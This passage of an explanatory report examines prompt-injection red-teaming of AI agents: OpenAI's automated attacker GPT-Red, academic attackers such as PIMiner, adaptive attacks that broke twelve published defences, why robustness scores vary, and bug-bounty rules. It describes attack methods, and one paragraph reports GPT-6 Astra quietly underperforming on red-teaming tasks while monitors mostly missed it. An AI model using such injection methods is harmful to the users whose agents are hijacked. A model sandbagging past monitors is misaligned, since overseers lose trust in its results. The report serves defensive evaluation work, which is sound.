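It achieved all three, using a message disguised as one from a trusted administrator. Software outside the model could detect this kind of lie by checking which account sent the message. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested in July.

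GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation before it attacked the real agent. An outsider would find it hard to build such a simulation of a one-off system in someone else's office.

In a third test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried, under the same conditions, to make OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. Each attacker could choose which scenario to work on next and carry over what it had learned, and OpenAI ran each three times. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled and GPT-Red broke harder ones. Codex ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, so the test is better evidence that attack training works than that the best coding agents are easy to break.

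### What the defenders gained

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the company's hardest test of direct injection, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of the model, failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct injections succeeded. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no sign that the model had become safer simply by refusing more.

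One of the largest gains was against attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, the most successful strategy in the human contest. On a difficult set of these attacks, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

Indirect injection, the more serious problem for agents, remained harder to resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates of 3.77% against Sol and, for the other two versions, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol's rate is about 75 times its rate for direct injection. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* notes that a sizable number of attacks would still succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts. At 3.77%, 1,000 attempts would produce about 38 successes.

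OpenAI continued this training with its next major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, gives these results, restated here as rates of success for the attacker:

| Test | What the figure counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Attempts that succeed | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections | Attempts that succeed | 3.77% | 0.21% |
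| Attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 contests | Scenarios broken within 15 attempts (estimated) | 27.0% | 8.5% |

At Astra's rate, about two in every 1,000 of GPT-Red's indirect attempts would succeed. The direct test can show little further improvement at 0.01%, and OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time.

### Resistance to an unfamiliar attacker

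GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and the test attacks for the first two rows, so those figures mainly measure how well a model resists an attacker it has practised against. The success rate of GPT-Red's indirect injections fell 18-fold from Sol to Astra, while that of the Gray Swan attacks, which are closer to an independent check, fell only about threefold.

One measure counts attempts, and the other counts scenarios broken within 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, the Gray Swan figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, which is still only a 3.5-fold improvement. Even that may overstate Astra's improvement, because OpenAI tested a version with safeguards enabled, and Gray Swan had selected the 1,810 attacks from contests held before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to it.

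OpenAI tested how far GPT-5.6's resistance would extend by withholding some material from its training. It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also withheld whole datasets and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. OpenAI had picked attacks already known to succeed, so the figures don't estimate how often an ordinary attack would work. They do show that a model can resist 99.95% of one set of attacks and a much smaller share of another.

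By contrast, GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in the dataset from the 2025 contest, except one that the automatic grader had wrongly counted as a success. The people who wrote those attacks had never seen GPT-5.6, so they could not adapt to it.

The history of GPT-Red is better evidence about new attackers. OpenAI had been training its models against predecessors of GPT-Red since at least GPT-5.3. This training gave the models some protection, and each release resisted attacks better than the one before. But GPT-Red was a stronger attacker, and it could still break nearly all the models it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. A future version of GPT-Red may do the same to GPT-5.6.

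Another worrying result comes from a test that OpenAI designed to study unwanted communication between agents. The test gave models a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, where messages urged the agent to do improper things, such as disclose private information. These messages fit the usual description of an indirect injection. GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, followed the instructions 52% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not a typical rate.

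Jailbreak tests offer more encouraging evidence. Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and Astra still refused at high rates. It also did better than earlier models against other unfamiliar attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns. These tests cover requests for forbidden content rather than planted instructions, but they suggest that robustness training can help a model resist attacks it wasn't trained on.

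A new model can also lose such gains. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covered GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse in both models and adjusted where they refuse high-risk requests. Worse jailbreak resistance doesn't show that the models became easier to inject, but a developer can't assume that a new model will keep all the robustness of the old one.

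OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red was trained less on images and on attacks that unfold over several turns. Its threat model also usually limits it to one tool response or a small group of files. GPT-5.6 has therefore had less training against attackers who send an assistant a series of emails or plant text in several places at once.

### Automated attackers from universities

Academic researchers have built automated attackers with much less compute. Search-based attackers use an existing language model to revise an attack on one case, then start over on the next. Other researchers train the attacking model by reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did.

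*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) classes two recent academic systems, AgentVigil and MUZZLE, as search-based. AgentVigil attacks agents without access to their internals, and MUZZLE targets web agents. PISmith, from March 2026, trains its attacker with reinforcement learning. According to *Agent Against Agent*, trained attackers generally succeed more often than search-based ones but typically need many queries to the target during training, often tens of thousands. An attacker trained on one model also tends to do poorly against others.

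Their own system, PIMiner, is a compromise that searches but also keeps written notes on what has worked and consults them in later cases. During training it sees each step the target agent takes. In testing it makes at most ten attempts per case and, like PISmith, sees only the agent's final output and whether the attack succeeded. A stranger who emails somebody's assistant usually has less access.

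The table compares PIMiner with PISmith and with PAIR, an older search-based method. It shows the share of cases in which each attack succeeded on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two public benchmarks of simulated agents. PISmith and PIMiner had up to ten attempts per case.

| | PAIR | PISmith | PIMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | None | A separate attacker for each target | One set of notes for all targets |
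| InjecAgent, GPT-5-nano | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5-nano | Not reported | 38% | 53% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | Not reported | 78% | 73% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1-nano | Not reported | 81% | 63% |

Wang, Yin and colleagues conclude that PIMiner performs about as well as the trained attackers, but the table supports this only roughly. On AgentDojo, PIMiner led only against GPT-5-nano, one of the four models it had practised on. It had not practised on the other two targets, whereas PISmith had trained an attacker for each. The researchers also took PISmith's results from its paper instead of rerunning it, and PIMiner's AgentDojo figures come from only 30 cases. All three targets are small models, and a benchmark on which two attackers reach 100% can't show which is better.

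PIMiner's results against larger models are more useful because some of them come from scenarios in the Gray Swan contest. The next table compares them with the success rate that the formula for repeated attempts predicts for ten average contest attempts. That prediction is probably too high.

| Target | Ten average human attempts (calculated) | PIMiner, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 76% |
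| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5% | 5% |

PIMiner had a large advantage against Sonnet 4.5, another of the models it had practised on. It had no visible advantage over an average participant against Opus 4.5, although its 5% success rate there represents a single success in a small sample of 21 scenarios. It did no better against that model on AgentDojo, where it broke 1 case in 30.

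PIMiner broke 13 of the 21 contest scenarios (62%) against GPT-5.1, a model it had not practised on. GPT-Red did better against the same model, at 84%, but the two results are only roughly comparable. With so few scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for PIMiner runs from about 41% to 79%. PIMiner had also trained on 20 other scenarios from the contest, while GPT-Red had trained on none, and OpenAI didn't hold GPT-Red to PIMiner's limit of ten attempts. Even so, PIMiner, which a university group built from a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, and a set of notes, came surprisingly close to a specially trained attacker.

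### Compute in place of skill

In the human contest, writing reusable attacks took rare skill. An automated attacker replaces some of that skill with compute, which anyone with enough money can buy. Training GPT-Red took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and OpenAI calls it the largest published safety training run of its kind. Probably only a handful of companies that build frontier models could afford a similar run. They would also benefit more than an outsider, because they can use each successful attack to train their next model.

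OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use it. As a result, outside researchers can't check the 0.05% figure or test other companies' models against GPT-Red.

Wang, Yin and colleagues estimate that querying target models while training PIMiner, a public tool, cost about $20, compared with more than $100 for a typical attacker trained by reinforcement learning against a model like GPT-5. The $20 doesn't include the Claude Code subscription that ran the attacker. For comparison, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues hired experts at a cost of about $52 per successful attack.

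Other attack methods can also use much of what PIMiner learns. When the researchers gave its notes to PAIR, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, PAIR's success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 14% to 52%. The search that produces such notes costs money, but a cheaper model can then use them.

A commercial model used as the attacker may not do its best. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A low attack success rate could then reflect a weak attempt by the attacker, even if the target is easy to break.

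For now, cheap automated attacks mostly threaten agents that run on weaker models. A small group can break many of those agents with a commercial subscription and ten attempts per case, while PIMiner broke Opus 4.5 in only 2 of 51 cases across both benchmarks. But the attacker in a system like PIMiner is an ordinary commercial model, so its users can switch to a more capable one when it comes out, without paying to train it.

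## Why do robustness scores for the same model differ so much?

Developers publish robustness scores so that customers can judge how easily an attacker could take over an agent. Scores for the same model can differ widely, even within one document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports five prompt injection tests. Without Anthropic's defences specifically against injection, between 0.07% and 56.87% of attempts succeeded.

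Fable 5.1 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, because *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgraded version on 9 November. Fable 5.1's September results are still useful because Anthropic published enough detail to trace most of the differences between scores to a cause.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts that succeed | Scenarios broken at least once | Attempts that succeed with extra safeguards |
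|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 attempts (estimated) | Not reported |
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 within 200 attempts | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 within 200 attempts | 12.80% |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 within 200 attempts | 0.07% |
| Browser | 2.64% | 10 of 110 within 10 attempts | 0% |

The extra safeguards are the probes that check incoming content. In the browser test, they also include the classifier that checks outgoing tool calls, and Anthropic calls the combination of probes and classifier auto mode.

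### Replaying old attacks

The Gray Swan benchmark is static, meaning it replays a fixed set of known attacks. Gray Swan took attacks that people submitted in its public contests, removed duplicates, and kept 1,804 that had worked on many different models. It then ran them in 37 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen.

Anthropic reports benchmark results only for models, such as Fable 5.1, that the contestants who wrote the attacks did not target. Contestants tailor their attacks to a specific model, so that model tends to score worse than an equally robust one they did not target. Leaving out the targeted models makes the comparison fairer, but every reported score then measures robustness to attacks developed on other models.

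The 1.0% is based on only five successful attacks, out of about 7,100 attempts Gray Swan made against Fable 5.1. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate per attempt could plausibly be between 0.02% and 0.16%. Attacks still succeeded far more often against other developers' models. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against the most robust of these, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Gray Swan tested those models through their public interfaces, which may include extra safeguards, but the test set-up alone is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

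Even the averaging method can change a score. For the older Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 0.6% for a single attempt on this benchmark. It also reports that between 1.13% and 1.43% of Fable 5's runs ended in a successful attack, depending on how the request was handled. Perhaps Anthropic weighted every scenario equally for the first figure and every run equally for the second.

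### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Anthropic warns that fixed datasets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". It cites *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 defences against injection and jailbreaking. For most of the defences, the original reported attack success rates were near zero. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

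An adaptive attacker proposes texts, scores how well each works against the defence, and uses the scores to write better ones. The researchers did this with evolutionary search, reinforcement learning, gradients (calculations from the model's internals that suggest which words to change), and more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they picked the method they expected to work best. The table shows the automated results.

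| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Special markers set trusted text apart | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO (against jailbreaks) | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
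| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
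| Melon | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76% to 95% |

Some of these results can be compared directly with static tests of the same defences. The fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers reported 2% on the same benchmark. The low scores were accurate for the attacks tested, but the defences had done little to fix the underlying weakness. The researchers saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked on a model with a protective prompt and the kinds that worked without one.

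The defences that rely on training failed in a way that was familiar from image recognition. Researchers in that field had found that training a model on a fixed set of manipulated pictures protects it poorly against new ones. Generating fresh attacks against the model as it trained helped, but only against the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI follows this second approach with GPT-Red.

These results don't show how hard the defences are to break. The researchers used a large computing budget to find out whether a defence could be broken at all. For the classifiers, they also let the attacker see how confident the classifier was about each text, which a stranger sending an email would not know. Each defence came with its own tests, so the table can't be used to rank them, and PIGuard's 71% is not necessarily better than Melon's 76%.

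The results are harder to attribute to unrealistic conditions because the human participants had limited information and feedback but still produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on Melon. These counts don't include failed attempts.

The researchers still consider classifiers easy to install and useful against unsophisticated attackers, but they object to calling a defence robust just because old attacks fail. In their view, a test can never prove robustness. It can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken" after a serious effort to break it.

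They also had to check their successes by hand. Many tests use a language model to judge whether an attack worked, and an attack optimised against such a judge may end up fooling the judge instead of the target.

### An attacker that has practised on the test

Anthropic's coding test uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then ran Shade unchanged against newer models, including Fable 5.1, in the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

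Gray Swan has since trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic ran both versions in September against the same models in the same scenarios, so the table shows how scores change when only the attacker improves. All the models had "thinking" switched on, so they wrote out their reasoning before acting.

| Model | Older Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
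|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The rate for Opus 5 rose 34-fold, and the robustness ranking of the four models is different in each column. Opus 5 looks considerably safer than the two Fable models against the older attacker, but it is the easiest of the four to break with the stronger one. Adding probes moves Fable 5.1 from second place to first.

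Anthropic describes the stronger version as a stress test with a "highly permissive threat model", because a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target's set-up and each failed attempt adds to the risk of being caught. This reasoning applies better to private mailboxes than to coding agents, whose set-up is easier to reproduce. Anthropic still plans to make the stronger version its main coding test, which makes sense because an attacker that succeeds only 0.3% of the time is too weak to reveal differences between good models.

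### The model that answered

An older model answered most of the requests in Fable 5.1's coding tests. Anthropic puts classifiers in front of Fable 5.1 to stop people from misusing it for hacking or biological weapons. When a classifier flags a request, an older model answers instead, which for hacking is Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave these classifiers on, so for the first time the published scores include the older model's answers.

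In the test with the stronger Shade, about 64% of the requests went to Opus 4.8, and they accounted for every successful attack. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself. The overall success rate of 56.87% therefore implies that attacks on Opus 4.8 worked about 89% of the time (0.5687 ÷ 0.64). The score depends on both how often a hacking classifier fires and how well an older model resists injection. If the classifier had fired half as often, the score might have been close to 28% with no change to either model.

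The split was even more lopsided with the older Shade. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 99% of those sent to Fable 5, so the two Fable models have almost the same score. It answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. Sonnet 5 has no such fallback, and Anthropic says this explains almost all of Sonnet 5's lead over the Fable models in this test.

The 2,826 requests are good evidence that Fable 5.1 is robust, but they do not show that it is nearly immune on its own, because they are not a random sample. The classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, which may well include the most effective attacks. Results from the static benchmark suggest that this selection matters. Attacks succeeded in 0.06% of the runs that were sent from Fable 5.1 to an older model, and in 1.13% of those sent from Fable 5. The classifiers sent on 23% of runs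 for Fable 5.1 and 60% for Fable 5, so the older model faced a different mix of attacks in each case.

The static benchmark also did not reveal the problem. Attacks succeeded about equally often whether Fable 5.1 answered (four of 5,471 runs) or the older model did (one of 1,653), and Anthropic concluded that the fallback does not reduce robustness on that test. But the fallback accounts for every successful attack by the stronger Shade.

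Which score matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who uses Fable 5.1 for coding gets the fallback along with the model, so for that user the 56.87% reflects a real weakness in the product, at least against this attacker and without probes. A researcher who wants to know whether Anthropic's training methods are improving learns very little from that figure. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

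### What the probes stopped

With probes enabled, the success rate of the stronger Shade against Fable 5.1 fell from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40.

Both figures are correct, and they answer different questions. On average, an attacker needed about two attempts per success without probes and about eight with them. That is a big difference to someone who can send one email and then has to wait. It makes almost no difference to someone with 200 attempts, who will get through nearly every scenario either way. (The formula for repeated attempts would predict a break in all 40, so the four that held must be much harder than the average.)

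The probes reduced successful attacks by 80% on Opus 5 and 61% on Fable 5, but by only 19% on Sonnet 5. This may be because an attack subtle enough to get past Sonnet 5 is also hard for a probe to detect. If so, the layers of a defence tend to fail on the same attacks, and multiplying their separate miss rates would underestimate how many attacks get past all of them.

The 12.80% may underestimate or overestimate the rate in real use. An attacker who had practised against the probes would probably get more through. But the coding test measured the probes alone, and Claude Code now also runs the tool-call classifier by default, which may lower the rate.

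### Screens and browsers

When Fable 5.1 operated a computer's screen, Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts, one of them through Opus 4.8. Probes made no difference, but with only two successes there was little to reduce. Shade succeeded five times against Opus 5, a difference that Anthropic says is indistinguishable from chance.

The static benchmark and the Shade tests rank coding and screen tasks in opposite order. On the benchmark, screen tasks were Fable 5.1's weakest area, with a 4.1% chance of a break within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding. In the Shade tests, coding was by far the weaker of the two. Part of the reversal is due to the attacker, because Gray Swan built its stronger version of Shade for coding only. Much of the rest is due to the fallback, since only 10% of the requests in the screen test went to the older model. Neither test shows whether Fable 5.1 itself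 is safer at coding or at screen tasks.

Thinking greatly affects these scores. On screen tasks, Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.18% of attempts with thinking and 3.57% without it. Gray Swan mislabelled some of these results in earlier system cards because a change in the default settings had turned thinking on for Claude 5 models in runs meant to exclude it. This unstated default could have changed a score about 20-fold, and nobody noticed it until later. The September figures use the corrected settings.

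The browser test consists of ten attack attempts in each of 110 simulated environments. Professional attackers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then replayed them against newer models. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, but in 21 of those 29, an older model, Opus 4.8, had taken over. Based on Anthropic's percentages, attacks succeeded in roughly 17% of the attempts that fell back to Opus 4.8 and in fewer than 1% of those that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

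With auto mode on, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. This set-up is the closest to what customers use, because Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, which never runs without probes. However, the test replayed attacks written to beat Opus 4.7, so their writers could not adapt them to auto mode.

In July, Anthropic reported that no attack had succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, tested in Anthropic's own software with its safeguards running. Without those safeguards, according to Anthropic, 3.70% of the attacks got through. The zero is easy to over-read, as in a headline from The Decoder suggesting that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based injection.

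### The same model on a new edition of the test

Test developers have to replace old attacks, or their tests no longer distinguish between models. Each replacement changes the scores, even when the models stay the same. In July, an attacker with 15 attempts at the Gray Swan benchmark had a 2.0% chance of breaking Opus 5 and a 2.8% chance of breaking Fable 5. By September, the figures were 4.8% and 6.5%.

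Between the two reports, the benchmark grew from 28 scenarios to 37 and gained 670 attacks. The September tests also ran with the misuse classifiers and their fallback, and the published results don't separate that effect from the effect of the new scenarios. If the larger benchmark were the only change and every scenario counted equally, Opus 5's average break rate on the nine new scenarios would have to be about 14% to produce the new score.

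Opus 5 stayed ahead of Fable 5, and both scores rose by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4. Comparing two models within one edition therefore seems reasonably safe here, but comparing one model's score across editions is not. A reader who compared the July score for Opus 5 with the September score for Fable 5.1 would conclude that the newer model was twice as robust, when the difference on the same edition is almost fivefold.

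By contrast, when Anthropic's browser test went from 129 environments to 110, the attack success rate without safeguards fell from 3.70% to 2.09% for Opus 5 and from 0.93% to 0.28% for Sonnet 5.

### What a score has to state

A robustness score needs at least five details before anyone can compare it with another:

- The unit counted. With probes, the stronger Shade beat Fable 5.1 in 12.80% of attempts but in 90% of scenarios.
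- The number of attempts allowed. VentureBeat reports that on screen tasks, the chance of breaking Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200. If that test had the 14 scenarios of the September one, 78.6% is 11 of them, and a single scenario more or less would move the score by seven points.
- What the attacker knows. An automated search beat Melon 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time when it knew exactly how Melon worked.
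- Which safeguards were on, including any that hand the request to another model.
- When the attacks were developed, and against which model.

The highest attack success rate in Fable 5.1's system card is 56.87%, measured across 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts each. The attacker, Shade, had trained on those scenarios against earlier Claude models. The probes were off, the misuse classifiers were on, and Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests. Anthropic reports all these conditions but not the date when Shade finished training. Without that date, a better score next year could mean that the model has improved or only that the attacker is out of date.

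## How do developers and outside testers use prompt injection to test agents?

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes a red-teaming exercise in detail. CAISI, part of NIST, worked with the UK AI Security Institute to attack agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model is long out of date, but testers still go through much the same stages.

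### Permission and a threat model

Planting an injection in a stranger's mailbox is an attack even if the sender is doing research, so testers first need permission. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers outside researchers a legal safe harbour and sets rules to protect customers' data. Researchers create an account for testing and, where possible, include a set code in its name to identify it as security research.

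Permission to test an agent is more complicated when the agent connects to other companies' services. OpenAI (2026) requires anyone testing connections made through MCP, a common standard for linking agents to tools, to follow those companies' terms.

The testers also need a threat model. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests asking "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the email assistant, the answer might be that a stranger who can send one message could steal the user's private mail.

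The organisers then choose which version to test. Testing an early version without safeguards shows how vulnerable the model is by itself, but the findings may be obsolete by release. Testing a released product shows the risks customers face, but only after they have started using it.

### A realistic environment

CAISI tested agents with AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack workspace and a bank. CAISI staff spent several days fixing bugs and adding three kinds of attack that the benchmark lacked. The attacker tried to make the agent run a program from an untrusted address, send out the user's files in bulk, or email a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. For the first kind, CAISI gave the agent a command line in an isolated container that stood in for the user's computer. An attack succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's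 task, and all three kinds often succeeded.

The isolation needs testing too, because a capable agent might find a way out. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan and outside testers attack the company's simulated environments to see whether anything can escape, and that Gray Swan monitors the agents for signs of escape. Contestants must supervise the agents they work with, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent.

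### Attempts and severity

The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and its British colleagues wrote new attacks using a random selection of the office tasks and then tried them on the rest, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. Since it worked on tasks the testers hadn't used to write it, it can't have merely exploited quirks of the ones they had. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the victim's set-up.

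CAISI then tried the attacks for five of the attacker's goals 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over 25, because a model's output varies from one run to the next.

An average like this can mix trivial harms with serious ones. One of the five goals was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to send out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. CAISI therefore recommends reporting the results for each task separately. Running a malicious script was the most worrying of the five, because it often succeeded and would make many other attacks possible.

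Microsoft rates prompt injections by severity. An injection is "critical" if it steals another user's data, or takes privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. The rating drops one level, to "important", if the user has to do something such as click a link. If the injection only changes what the model writes, Microsoft treats it as a content issue and assesses it separately.

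The scale is easy to apply but fits some cases badly. An injection that makes an assistant leave a contract deadline out of its summary would seem to count as a content issue, though it could harm the user more than a leaked email would. The scale also doesn't account for how often an attack works, although Microsoft says it considers ease of exploitation as well.

### Fixing, retesting and the Atlas cycle

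After a fix, testers repeat the attack. If it fails, they know only that this attack no longer works. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes turning good findings into automated tests that the company can rerun on later models. Those tests catch old weaknesses that come back, but somebody still has to look for new ones.

OpenAI, for example, keeps looking for new prompt injections that work against ChatGPT Atlas's browser agent. In December 2025, it reported that its automated attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, had found a new class of them. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a record of the agent's actions and reasoning. The attacker can revise the injection several times using this feedback before it submits a final version. It has an advantage over outsiders because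 OpenAI doesn't show them the agent's reasoning.

Most earlier automated attackers had found simple failures, such as a single unwanted tool call. This one could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and the resignation letter to the chief executive was one of the attacks it found. It also used some strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

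OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed. It also studies the records of those attacks for weaknesses outside the model, such as in its monitoring or the safety instructions in the prompt. If real attackers start using a new technique, OpenAI can imitate it and respond in the same way. The December update gave every Atlas user a retrained model with stronger safeguards around it, and OpenAI kept searching for attacks.

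OpenAI concedes that it will probably never solve prompt injection completely, so it aims to make attacks steadily harder and more costly. The goal is sensible, but OpenAI didn't publish attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much harder the attacks became.

### Where the attacks come from

A developer's own staff have the most access. They can attack unreleased versions, read the model's reasoning and start before outsiders know the product exists. But they work for the company whose product they are judging. Ahmad and colleagues value outside testers partly for reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest and partly for knowing things the staff don't.

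Contractors can get nearly as much access as staff if they agree to confidentiality. Gray Swan runs private contests for AI developers with vetted participants who sign nondisclosure agreements, and some of these contests use models without guardrails. Its public contests use only models with guardrails but attract far more people. In October 2026, Gray Swan opened its largest yet, an indirect injection contest with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the startup Reflection AI. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed had offered $40,000.

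Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, test the product that customers use. But they don't give a developer an attack success rate, because nobody reports failed attempts. Many reports also lead to no change. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* counts more than 140 reports about generative AI products in the first year, of which about one in six led to a change. AI has since made it much easier to write a plausible report. In *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, Hale (2026) says that GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private programme after receiving a large number of AI-generated submissions.

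Free tools are the easiest starting point for a company without a red team. Nvidia's garak sends a model a large library of known attacks and checks the replies. Microsoft's PyRIT lets testers script longer attacks, including some where a second model writes each new message. Promptfoo can test a whole application and repeat the tests whenever its code changes. CAISI has released its improved version of AgentDojo, which works with Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software.

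A clean result from any of these tools is weak evidence if the attacks are old, as CAISI's exercise showed.

### What a bounty pays for an injection

OpenAI used to exclude problems like prompt injection from its bug bounty. In 2023 it said that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Its Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, accepts prompt injection only if the attacker's text hijacks somebody else's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. Jailbreaks are still out of scope, apart from occasional private campaigns.

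OpenAI also requires the attack to work at least 50% of the time. This makes reports easier to check, but it is a poor measure of danger. An email that hijacks 10% of the assistants that read it would not qualify, but an attacker can send it to thousands of people. Ten trials are also too few to check the threshold reliably, because an attack that works 40% of the time will succeed in at least five of them about 37% of the time.

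Microsoft accepts a prompt injection report only if the injection has a security impact on someone other than the attacker. Its Copilot bounty pays up to $30,000, but injection comes under "inference manipulation", which has a maximum of $8,000. A report that also qualifies as information disclosure could earn up to $12,000, because Microsoft pays the highest award that applies. It doesn't usually pay for known problems, or for whole categories of flaw that it is already trying to mitigate.

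In *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced a separate Google reward programme for AI flaws. They ask people to report objectionable content through the product's feedback button, which records the details the safety teams need. An injection with real consequences can earn a reward, such as one that makes Google Home unlock a door (OODA Loop, *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*).

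| Programme | What the injection has to do | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijack another person's agent at least half the time | $7,500 |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Harm the security of someone other than the attacker | $8,000 as inference manipulation |
| Google, AI programme | Cause a harmful action or a data leak | $20,000 or $30,000, depending on the report |

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the OpenAI figure and says the top reward requires a serious, consistently reproducible problem and clear advice on how to fix it. The lower Google figure comes from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, and the higher Google figure may include bonuses.

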